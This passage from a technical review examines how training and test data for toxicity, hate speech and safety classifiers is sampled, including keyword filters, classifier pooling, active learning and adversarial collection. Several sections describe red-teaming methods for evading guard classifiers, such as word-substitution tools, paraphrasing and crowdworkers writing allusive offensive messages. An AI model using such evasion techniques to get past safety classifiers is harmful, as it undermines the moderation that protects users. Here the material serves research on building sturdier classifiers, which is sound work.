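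Two years later, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, audited 270 ToxicChat items and changed 39 labels (14.44%). This figure measures something different from the estimated 11 errors among thousands of skipped prompts. CourtGuard is a system in which language models debate whether a chatbot's response breaks a written policy. Three auditors reviewed items on which it disagreed with the dataset, and changed a label only when all three sided with CourtGuard. Many of the changes came from judging the response when ToxicChat had labelled the prompt. For example, a toxic prompt with an empty response became "safe". Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to this mismatch and to messy data, and less to annotators' errors.

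An audit of that kind can't show how many toxic prompts Perspective missed, because it doesn't sample the skipped prompts at random. Reading a sizeable sample doesn't have to take long. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two researchers reviewed 1,874 GitHub conversations in about 16 combined hours.

ToxicChat's second-stage prompts that score below 0.037 already have human labels. Counting the toxic ones would test the threshold on about four times as many low-scoring prompts as the trial did, but it requires their Perspective scores from 2023. Anyone who didn't save those scores can only approximate them with the current model, and only until December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Reading a random sample of the 4,532 skipped prompts would require no scores.

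## Hate speech datasets: from keyword filters to pooled classifiers

Hate speech researchers encountered the same problem years before ToxicChat, and most of them used a cruder filter than Perspective. They searched social media for posts containing particular words and labelled only the matches. A word list is a very simple classifier that flags exactly the posts that contain a listed word.

Dataset builders searched for tweets by keyword because hate speech is rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets representative of one day on Twitter in 2022, and on average across languages 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a team has to read about 345 random tweets to find a hateful one. Keyword searches are still common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 73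 that used them and seven that applied a threshold to another model's scores. The 15 African-language datasets in *AfriHate* (2025) also began with keywords, though its builders crowdsourced some of the words and collected other tweets by hand.

### What the search words brought in

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets of abusive posts, a broader category than hate speech. Three started from a random sample and then increased the share of abusive posts, for example by adding posts from blocked users. The other three focused on topics that attract abuse.

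Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, the most widely used of the topic-based datasets, has about 16,000 tweets collected with 17 search terms. Many of its sexist tweets complain about women commentating on football. As a result, "commentator" is the word most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset, and "football" comes third. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

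The search also drew heavily on a few authors. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise those three authors.

The classifier's macro F1 (the average of its F1 on abusive posts and on other posts) was 80.5% when it was trained and tested on different parts of this dataset. It fell to 76.3% without the 17 search terms, and to 74.7% without 25 topic words unrelated to abuse. On the other five datasets, the classifier scored between 53% and 62%. On one of those five, a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 46%.

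Some of that last drop comes from differences between websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of the website from that of the sampling method by drawing random and topic-based samples from the same source. On Wikipedia discussion pages, F1 on abusive posts was 65.6% with a random sample and 52.0% with a topic-based one. On the platform Civil Comments, the figures were 33.7% and 28.9%. Topic-based sampling lowered scores on both sites, but the difference between the sites was larger.

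Keyword searches for a topic can evidently bring in a lot of indirect abuse. In the topic-based datasets, 33 to 51% of abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 65 to 77% in the other three datasets. Razo and Kübler doubted the lexicon, though, because it also matched 77% of the non-abusive posts in their random Wikipedia sample. With a stricter list of 151 words, topic-based samples had about as much explicit abuse as random ones on Wikipedia, and more on Civil Comments. The effect probably depends on the search words, since slurs select for blunt wording and topic words mostly select for subject matter.

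### Twenty-five classifiers in place of a word list

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to find hateful tweets without any search words. They borrowed a method called pooling from the evaluation of search engines, where nobody can afford to judge a million documents for every query. As Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe it, organisers run many search systems on the same query, take the top results from each, and have people judge everything in the combined list. They presume that all other documents are irrelevant. (Search researchers call the combined list the "pool". Below, the word keeps its earlier meaning.)

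Rahman and colleagues adapted the method in four steps:

1. They collected a random sample of tweets from May and June 2017. After cleaning, the pool held about 13.6 million English tweets.
2. They trained five types of model, from naive Bayes to the language model BERT, on each of five earlier hate speech datasets. This produced 25 classifiers.
3. Every classifier scored every tweet, and a tweet qualified if at least one score reached a set threshold.
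4. They drew tweets at random from those that qualified, and three crowd workers labelled each one. The final round covered 4,999 tweets, of which 4,725 remained after the team removed inconsistent answers.

Rahman and colleagues drew tweets at random in the last step to add variety, because they had found that labelling only the top-scoring tweets produced a narrower range of hate speech. But they drew only from tweets above the threshold, so no one labelled a tweet that all 25 classifiers scored low. They acknowledge that some of those tweets may be hateful. They at least left all the low-scoring tweets out of the dataset, whereas the ToxicChat team labelled its unread prompts non-toxic.

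### What relative coverage counts

To compare datasets, Rahman and colleagues defined a measure called relative coverage. If $N_T$ is the number of hateful posts in a dataset and $N_{TH}$ is the number of those that contain a known hate word, then

$$\text{relative coverage} = 100 \times \frac{N_T - N_{TH}}{N_{TH}}$$

The known hate words come from two public lists that Founta and colleagues had used for a 2018 dataset combining random and keyword sampling. The denominator counts only hateful posts with a listed word, so the pooled dataset's 14.6% means it has about 15 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. Tweets without a listed word make up 12.7% of all its hateful tweets.

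The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | Method | Hateful | Relative coverage | Hateful tweets without a hate word, per 1,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Pooling | 14.1% | 14.6% | 18 |
| Founta and colleagues | Random and keywords | 5.0% | 10.4% | 5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Keywords | 31% | 0% | 0 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Keywords | 15% | 0% | 0 |
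| Grimminger and Klinger | Keywords | 11.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Keywords | 5.8% | 0% | 0 |

The top two rows differ modestly in relative coverage. Pooling's bigger advantage is efficiency, since it found nearly four times as many of these tweets for the same amount of labelling. But some of that advantage may come from differences in labelling. Founta and colleagues had a separate category for abusive tweets, while Rahman and colleagues' workers could choose only "hateful" or "not hateful" and sometimes marked merely offensive tweets as hateful.

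The zeros are assumptions rather than counts, and they would be correct if every tweet in a keyword dataset contained a word from the two lists. But Waseem and Hovy searched for terms such as "WomenAgainstFeminism", and Wiegand and colleagues found a word from their own lexicon in only 44% of the abusive tweets in that dataset. Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon differs from the two lists, but a true figure of zero still seems unlikely.

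Relative coverage also does not account for topics or authors. A dataset containing only complaints about female football commentators would score very well if few of the complaints contained a slur.

### Detectors on hate without hate words

Rahman and colleagues then trained three existing types of detector on 80% of the pooled dataset and tested them on the rest. The BERT model caught 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a hate word (55%), but only 4 of the 15 that didn't (27%). Of the two older neural networks, one caught two of those 15 and the other caught one. Both had reported F1 scores above 90% on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, but here they reached about 35% on hateful tweets with a hate word. These scores aren't directly comparable, because other researchers had found errors in the original tests and Rahman and colleagues used the corrected versions.

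Fifteen tweets is also a very small sample, so the exact 95% interval for BERT's recall on them is wide, from 8 to 55%. The upper end just reaches BERT's recall on the other hateful tweets. The training data can't have helped much, since it had only about 70 hateful tweets without a hate word.

Many of these tweets are probably borderline rather than disguised. One of the paper's examples is a joke that a party controlling all three branches of government and still getting nothing done must be Republican. The three workers were unanimous on at most about one in ten of the hateful tweets without a hate word. A detector that misses one of the others may be giving the same label as the worker who was outvoted.

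### Whether the classifiers miss different things

Pooling helps most when each classifier catches something that the others miss. If classifier *i* has recall $r_i$ on some type of post, and the classifiers' misses are unrelated, the share that at least one of them catches is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - r_i)$$

If 25 classifiers each catch 10% of disguised posts independently, about 93% of the posts are flagged by at least one classifier. If they all catch the same 10%, the pool catches no more than a single classifier would.

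Rahman and colleagues' classifiers may be closer to the second case, because all five of their training datasets came at least partly from keyword searches. Using five types of model changes how a classifier learns from those examples but adds no new examples. Two thirds of the tweets in the pooled test set contain a listed hate word, even though nobody searched for one. This suggests that the classifiers had learned much of the old word lists, though there is no figure for random tweets to compare it with. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on earlier datasets, but argue that a model also learns from the other words in hateful posts, so it can recognise some hate that lacks the usual vocabulary. The dataset contains about 85 such tweets, so this does work to some extent.

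Search-engine researchers have studied the problem more thoroughly. Buckley and colleagues examined a collection of about a million news stories, for which 50 search runs had each contributed their top 55 documents on each of 50 topics. The relevant documents found this way disproportionately contained words from the topic's title, even though the runs used many different methods, some with human help, and the organisers had expected good coverage. Most sensible search systems rank documents with title words first, and a large collection contains enough of these to crowd out the rest.

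One run built its queries differently, from the 250 terms that appeared most often in documents people had judged relevant in an earlier collection. It performed only slightly above the median overall, but it contributed about 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had submitted. When Buckley and colleagues removed those documents from the judgments, the run's score fell by 23%. All but one of the other runs lost 8% or less in the same test.

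The equivalent check for hate speech would count the hateful tweets that only one of the 25 classifiers had selected. Rahman and colleagues didn't report this count, but any team that saves each classifier's scores can compute it without further labelling. Teams pooling current guards have particular reason to run the check, because Karne gained little by pairing them.

### Active learning from a handful of examples

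Rahman and colleagues also tried a method that needs no earlier datasets. They trained a simple classifier on five hateful and five non-hateful tweets, used it to choose the next tweet to label, retrained it, and repeated the process. Choosing the tweet with the highest hate score worked better than uncertainty sampling. After labelling half the tweets, they had found about 80% of the hateful ones.

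They also report an F1 of at least 90% at that point, but that score counts the human labels as part of the system's output. If people have already found 80% of the hateful tweets, F1 is 89% even when the classifier finds none of the rest.

A bigger limitation is that the team ran this test only on the 4,725 pooled tweets, which all 25 classifiers had already helped select. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether active learning finds the kinds of hate that those classifiers miss.

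Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested something close to that in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a small language model to find comments that attack religious groups. Such comments made up 1.3% of their data. The 50 hateful comments in the starting set all targeted Muslims, as they might if someone had searched for a few anti-Muslim terms. The model then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, in ten rounds. The table shows its recall afterwards, averaged over 25 repetitions.

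| How the next comments were chosen | Hate against Muslims | Hate against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Core-Set | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Discriminative active learning chooses which comments to label without using the hate score. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments that look least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 targeted groups missing from the starting set.

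Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to the biased starting set. The model confidently rates hate against other groups as harmless, so uncertainty sampling seldom selects it for labeling. That is surely part of the reason, but uncertainty sampling also caught only 5% of the hateful comments when the starting set covered all the religious groups, so it would have done badly anyway.

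Choosing unfamiliar examples doesn't always solve the problem either. Core-Set also selects comments far from the labelled ones, but it did no better than random selection on the missing groups. Precision stayed below 20% for every method. On a second task, sorting news articles by topic, the biased start hardly mattered, and every active-learning method found 86 to 91% of the articles on the missing topic.

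### Labelling some of the low scorers

None of these methods measures how much hate speech scores low. In their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets with the best available classifier for each language, and about half of the hateful ones fell in the top 3.2%. A filter set at that threshold would give labellers one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 without it. It would also discard the other half of the hateful tweets, which would make up about one in 670 of the discarded tweets.

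*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores also differ in content from hateful tweets in general. Across 12 languages and countries, they were more often political in ten and more often about gender in seven, and annotators disagreed more about them. Political hate was also scarcer in academic datasets than on Twitter in two thirds of the cases. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, had a mean of 40% on those datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of that gap exists because hate is rare in random tweets. But detectors did better where the targets covered by academic datasets matched those on Twitter, while having more labelled data showed no clear benefit.

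A dataset can deliberately include tweets with low classifier scores. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) contains 10,000 Persian tweets, half drawn at random and half drawn in equal numbers from ten bands of classifier scores, ranging from 0 to 0.1 up to 0.9 to 1. Overall, 31% of the tweets were hateful. Unlike Rahman and colleagues' threshold, this method gave every tweet in the pool some chance of selection, so the reweighting described in the opening section would work here.

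In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to keywords. They collected YouTube comments that mention gender, hateful or not, from India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country they labelled 1,500 comments that matched a keyword, 1,500 drawn at random, and 200 that matched no keyword. About 66% of the keyword matches mentioned gender, compared with 24 to 35% of the random comments. A team can use the 200 non-matching comments to test a classifier on text that a keyword filter would have discarded.

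## Keeping only what the classifier missed: two adversarial data collections

Some teams have reversed the filter and keep an example only if the current classifier misses it, the opposite of the choice WildTeaming made with its low-risk pruner. Disguised requests are the ones a classifier tends to miss, so this looks like a cure for the skew that filtering causes. It introduces a skew of its own, though. For a fixed pool, the kept-mix formula from the opening section still applies, with each type's miss rate in place of its recall:

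$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,(1-r_k)}{\sum_j p_j\,(1-r_j)}$$

In the invented pool, the classifier missed 35 blunt requests, 100 borderline ones and 90 disguised ones. If the team kept only those 225, disguised requests would make up 40% of the harmful prompts, up from 10%. Borderline requests would rise from 20% to 44% and become the largest group, and blunt ones would fall from 70% to 16%.

### Workers against an offensive-language classifier

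In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but a classifier marked safe. The initial classifier was a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers had two tries to earn each point and could earn up to five points, which had no cash value.

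After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and began another round. In the second and third rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who did not have to get past a classifier.

The two collections differ in wording. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8%, 5.8% and 9.8%, respectively. People who read 100 messages of each kind, without knowing which was which, found figurative language in 19% of the first-round attacks and 11% of the ordinary messages. They needed world knowledge to understand 14% and 8%, respectively. The content also changed, with bullying falling from 60% to 28%.

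Workers found each round harder. Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of five to 2.56 and then 1.6. In the third round, the newest classifier flagged 78% of the messages that the original classifier would have passed.

The next table shows how many offensive messages each classifier caught. Each adversarial round has 100 offensive test messages. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

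| Offensive messages added to training | Caught, round 1 | Caught, round 2 | Caught, round 3 | Caught, original test | False alarms per 100 offensive comments, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (by design) | 0 (by design) | 0 (by design) | 82% | 14 |
| 3,000 ordinary | 58 | 20 | 8 | 82% | 18 |
| 1,000 adversarial | 70 | 0 (by design) | 22 | 84% | 23 |
| 2,000 adversarial | 81 | 57 | 0 (by design) | 85% | 31 |
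| 3,000 adversarial | 86 | 59 | 50 | 86% | 35 |

The scores of zero are uninformative because a message entered a round only if the classifiers in use had missed it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes some mistakes.

Most of the other large numbers come from classifiers that had trained on messages from the same round as the test messages. The fairest test on later attacks uses the classifier trained on the first 1,000 adversarial messages, which caught 22 of the 100 third-round messages. The classifier trained on three times as many ordinary messages caught 8. Workers had written the third-round messages to get past a newer classifier that had also trained on those first 1,000 adversarial messages, so 22 may understate the benefit of adversarial training.

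However, this protection did not extend far beyond single messages. In a fourth round, workers wrote offensive replies within a conversation, and their average score rose again to 2.89. The newest classifier flagged only about 19% of the replies that the original had passed. Many of these replies are offensive only in context, and the newest classifier had trained on single messages.

On the original Wikipedia test, adversarial training raised recall slightly but multiplied false alarms by about two and a half. Part of the increase in false alarms comes from calibration. The researchers tuned each classifier's threshold on data like its new training data, and a threshold that flags more messages scores better on the adversarial data. The choice of safe examples probably contributed too. Workers wrote only offensive messages, so the researchers added nine safe ones for each, all taken from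 friendly small talk. The new data therefore had no harmless messages in the allusive style of the attacks. Karne's guard, trained on data with the same gap, learned to treat soft wording as a sign of harm.

Later collections have dealt with this by asking for examples of both labels. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German hate speech dataset of 10,996 examples, built over four rounds, in which 57.6% of the examples are not hate speech. The dataset also includes many examples that failed to fool the model, as only 41.3% of first-round examples fooled it.

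### Story continuations and a score of 0.05

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used the same filter to pursue a much higher standard of reliability, aiming to avoid even a single failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury.

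The researchers trained a first classifier on ordinary story snippets and then attacked it in three ways. First, contractors wrote snippets by hand and could submit one only if they believed it described an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers discarded every paraphrase the classifier rejected until they had five to ten accepted ones per snippet. Finally, contractors rewrote snippets under the same 0.05 limit, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

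Other people then labelled everything that passed:

| Source of training snippets | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

More than half of the handwritten snippets were not labelled injurious, although their writers had believed they were. (The percentages may leave out snippets marked "Unsure", which the researchers treated as injurious in training.) Nearly four in five of the paraphrases that passed the filter weren't labelled injurious either. Some paraphrases lose the injury, and those are the ones a good classifier lets through. WildTeaming pruned low-scoring rewrites to avoid this problem, and the paraphrase results suggest that the concern was justified. Redwood kept the low scorers and paid for new labels, which cost more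 but recovered over 2,600 injurious paraphrases that the classifier had missed.

### Harder to break, but no more reliable on ordinary stories

To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers removed one ordinary snippet from the training data for each adversarial one they added. Adversarial snippets made up 11% of the final classifier's training data. The researchers set its rejection threshold at 0.18%, far below the 5% used during collection.

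Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 against the last, and without it, from 20 to 44. The 44-minute average has a wide 95% interval, from 31 to 67 minutes.

On ordinary stories, performance did not measurably change. Both the first and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, and they wrongly rejected 25.5% and 24.5% of the harmless ones. The adversarial data did no visible damage, whereas in Dinan and colleagues' experiment such data led to false alarms. Redwood's adversarial snippets carried both labels and made up a small part of the training data, and either fact could explain the difference. But because the first classifier missed only two injurious snippets, this test could show almost no reduction in misses.

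The remaining failures were somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst attack on the first classifier referred openly to a missing hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

The collection rule could make it look as if training had fixed the serious failures first. Contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do both was to move towards the border of what counted as an injury. One of the researchers used the same tool differently and, after about an hour, got a plain description of a character's death past the classifier.

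Redwood's researchers later judged that they had fallen well short of their goal and that their first announcement had been too positive. The project had not reduced the rate of failures on random stories or eliminated very serious ones, and it took about 40 minutes to find another unmistakable death that the classifier missed. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep repeating simple tactics. They also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise text that looked like an attack.

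A follow-up check supports that suspicion. The classifier gave more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites a score below 0.5, although about two thirds of them were labelled injurious. Yet nearly all the injurious ones scored above its strict threshold of 0.18%. Training had apparently raised the scores for such text enough to pass that threshold, without teaching the classifier that most of it described an injury. The researchers didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since better execution might have produced a better result.

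### Why apparent misses attract wrong labels

Redwood's labels illustrate a general problem with this filter. Suppose a share *e* of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless, and the classifier correctly passes all of those. If its recall on the truly harmful examples is *r*, the share of its apparent misses that are label errors is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

If 2% of the "harmful" labels are wrong and recall is 80%, about 9% of the apparent misses are label errors. At 98% recall, about half are. Label errors therefore make up a larger share of what the filter keeps as the classifier improves, so later rounds need more checking than early ones.

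Existing datasets show the same concentration of errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined were wrong. When a language model disagreed with a label at over 95% confidence, the label was a human error in more than two thirds of cases. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), which collected questions about images, reports both the rate at which writers claimed to have fooled the model and the rate that other people confirmed.

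Besides outright errors, the misses include borderline cases. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test snippets and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test labels had no "Unsure" option. Labellers had to answer yes or no, and they recorded many borderline attacks as injuries.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured both this effect and the dependence on a single model. They removed examples from four language-understanding tests if simple classifiers could answer them using one model's internal representations. They did this with each of 18 models as the filter, then ran all 18 on the remaining examples. On the two tests that recorded individual annotators' labels, stronger filtering models left examples on which the original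 annotators had agreed less.

The remaining examples were harder for nearly every model, so their difficulty wasn't specific to the model that selected them. But they were hardest for models built on the same base as the filter. All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking when tested on a set filtered by their own base model. The experiment covered only test sets, so it doesn't show the effect of training on such examples. It does suggest that a team using one classifier to choose attacks will learn most about that classifier's weaknesses. Phang and colleagues propose filtering with several different models, which might reduce this dependence but wouldn't remove the excess of disputed examples.

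### Misses compared with a random draw from the same writers

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that separated the effect of keeping only misses from the effect of asking people to write attacks. Workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. The researchers randomly assigned them to fool a BERT model, to fool an ELECTRA model, or to write questions with no model present. Workers with a model to fool earned a bonus for each success.

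From the passages where at least one question fooled BERT, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each:

- only the questions that fooled BERT
- the same number per passage, drawn at random from the five that the same group of workers had written
- the same number per passage from workers who had no model to fool

The random draw still contains many successful attacks, probably half or more, because each passage contributes as many questions as had fooled the model on that passage. It also contains failed attempts, which the first set excludes.

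The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, a third model, answered exactly right after training on each set. In the lower rows, the training data also includes the 23,100 original questions that BERT had trained on. The second and last columns are averages over several published datasets.

| Training data | New questions that fooled BERT | Three earlier adversarial tests | Original test | Twelve outside datasets |
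|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling questions only | 49.2% | 32.8% | 41.4% | 38.0% |
| Random draw from the same writers | 48.0% | 33.5% | 50.6% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 24.3% | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Original data alone | 7.3% | 26.7% | 73.5% | 46.6% |
| Original data + fooling questions | 49.5% | 36.9% | 72.6% | 42.2% |
| Original data + random draw | 47.6% | 37.0% | 72.8% | 47.0% |
| Original data + ordinary questions | 41.5% | 28.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |

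Almost all the improvement against attacks came from asking people to write attacks, and discarding the failed attempts added very little. Training on the random draw worked about as well as training on the fooling questions on every adversarial test, and better on all twelve outside datasets. Adding the fooling questions to the original data made RoBERTa worse on the outside datasets, while adding the random draw did no harm on average.

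The first words of the questions show what the filter removed. Each set had 1,130 held-out questions, and the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random draw and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues think that BERT was probably good at questions about dates and that writers learned to avoid them. The filter then removed most of the ones they still wrote. A model trained on the remaining questions sees few examples of a common and easy kind.

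Wrong labels may also have contributed. If a writer marks the wrong answer and BERT gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and threw out all the work of anyone with too many errors, but they didn't compare error rates between the questions that fooled BERT and the rest.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

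A single round may be too short a test, because writers can reuse the same few tricks until someone retrains the model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a small task in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, and a model predicted whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group had no model to fool, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

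After the first four rounds, the ordinary statements had produced the most accurate model. By the end, the group facing the updated model had produced the best one. On a test that experts had written without a model, it made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary statements, while individual human annotators averaged 93.2%. The adversarial statements were also more varied and complex than the ordinary ones. Each cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value.

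This is the best evidence for collecting attacks, but not for keeping only misses. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model, but statements that failed to fool it also stayed in the data. Other workers relabelled every statement, and the researchers discarded those without strong agreement, which removed 37% of the statements from the group facing the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones. The procedure therefore avoided two of the filter's main drawbacks.

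The data also helped ALBERT, a newer model that the workers had not attacked. It reached 85.8% accuracy after training on the updated-model data, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary data. However, none of the collections improved accuracy on two outside tests. The workers wrote thousands of statements about the same ten paragraphs, which let the model improve quickly on those paragraphs. A guard that has to handle every kind of harmful request could need far more rounds to get the same benefit.

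### What the ordinary data does

Both the offensive-language project and the injury project trained on ordinary data alongside the attacks. Dinan and colleagues had to, because all the workers' messages had the same label, and a classifier trained on them alone could score perfectly by flagging everything. They added the safe small talk and continued to train on the Wikipedia comments. Redwood's attacks had both labels but included few everyday stories, which would make up nearly all of the final classifier's input.

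In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 41.4% on the original test when trained on fooling questions alone, and 72.6% when the original data was added. But on the outside datasets, training on the mixture still gave worse results than training on the original data alone. Ordinary data protects performance on the kinds of example it contains, so a team training a guard needs ordinary prompts that resemble its own traffic, including harmless ones written in the style of the attacks.

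The value of keeping only the misses depends on whether users will attack the model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) avoids adversarially optimised questions because they generally don't resemble the difficult cases in ordinary use, unless users optimise their own inputs in the same way. People trying to get past a guard do optimise their inputs, so misses are more useful for training a guard than for training a model that answers questions about Wikipedia. Misses help most when the classifier already handles ordinary cases well, someone other than the writer checks the labels, and the team retrains often enough that writers have to find new tricks.

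Even then, a team has little reason to throw away failed attempts. Judging by the share of messages that got past the classifiers, Dinan and colleagues' workers wrote about 10,000 messages over three rounds to produce the 3,000 that entered the dataset. The other 7,000 or so were also attempts at subtle offence, and in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, keeping failed attempts prevented most of the damage.

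## Active learning in moderation systems: random, high-scoring and uncertain samples

Chatbot users send real attacks every day, so the company running the chatbot doesn't need to pay people to invent every one, but the real attacks are hard to find among millions of ordinary messages. In active learning, a team uses its current classifier to help choose a few thousand messages for people to label, retrains the classifier and repeats. Choosing messages this way can skew the training data much as a filter does, but people label every chosen message, and the rest can stay unlabeled instead of being marked "safe".

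### Three streams at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues describe the loop behind OpenAI's 2022 moderation tool. They took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with their latest model. They then chose items for labelling in three parallel streams:

- a random draw, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic
- a random draw from the items that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely to be harmful
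- the items whose score in some category was closest to 0.5, which is uncertainty sampling

Finally, they used metadata to group the items from the combined streams, and sampled from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group with 10,000 candidates would then supply ten times as many items as a group with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. They also changed the balance between the streams over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

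To test this strategy, they ran the loop twice, once with the three streams and once with random sampling alone. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production items, chose about 2,000 for people to label, and retrained the model. The overall gain, from 3.4% undesired items to about 40%, hides differences between categories:

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
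|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |

If these rates apply to all 6,000 or so items in each run, random sampling found about two examples of threatening hate, too few for a model to learn much from, and active learning found about forty. Markov and colleagues report that active learning improved the model more than random sampling did in every category, by up to a factor of ten in rare ones.

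The selection also changed the mix of categories. The most favoured category gained about twice as much as the least favoured, which is a mild skew by the standards of the earlier sections, though the ratios for the rarest categories are rough because they have so few random examples. The undesired items found by active learning had about 1.3 undesired labels each, compared with about one for those found by random sampling. Items that break several rules at once are probably easier to recognise, so the selection may have favoured blatant cases within each category.

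That could easily have happened. At the rate found in the random sample, each batch of 500,000 contained about 17,000 undesired items, and active learning picked about 800 of them.

The experiment compares the whole mixture with random sampling, so it can't show what each stream contributed. Markov and colleagues measured progress on about 5,500 production items, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two examples of threatening hate. If they used a classifier to find more, the requests that classifiers confidently miss would be scarce in the test data too.

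### The errors that label checks missed

Active learning depends on human labels, and OpenAI had auditors check them. Auditing random items was uninformative because almost all were harmless, so annotators' accuracy looked high however well they labelled. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The first ten reveal false alarms, and Markov and colleagues say the second ten give an estimate of recall.

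That estimate covers only harmful items that the model had already recognised. Suppose an annotator labels a disguised request from the random stream as safe, and the model gives it a score of 0.02. The request can't appear among the first ten, because its label is "safe", or among the second ten, because its score is too low.

A second check had a similar gap. From time to time, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged every item whose label disagreed with the model's prediction and audited a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the flagged items. This is a sensible way to find careless mistakes, but it doesn't flag items whose disguise both the annotator and the model missed, because the label and the prediction agree.

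### Cluster-Margin at Google

In uncertainty sampling, the most uncertain examples are often near-copies of each other, so a team can use hundreds of labels on a single confusing template. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of guard models, describes a method for avoiding this called Cluster-Margin.

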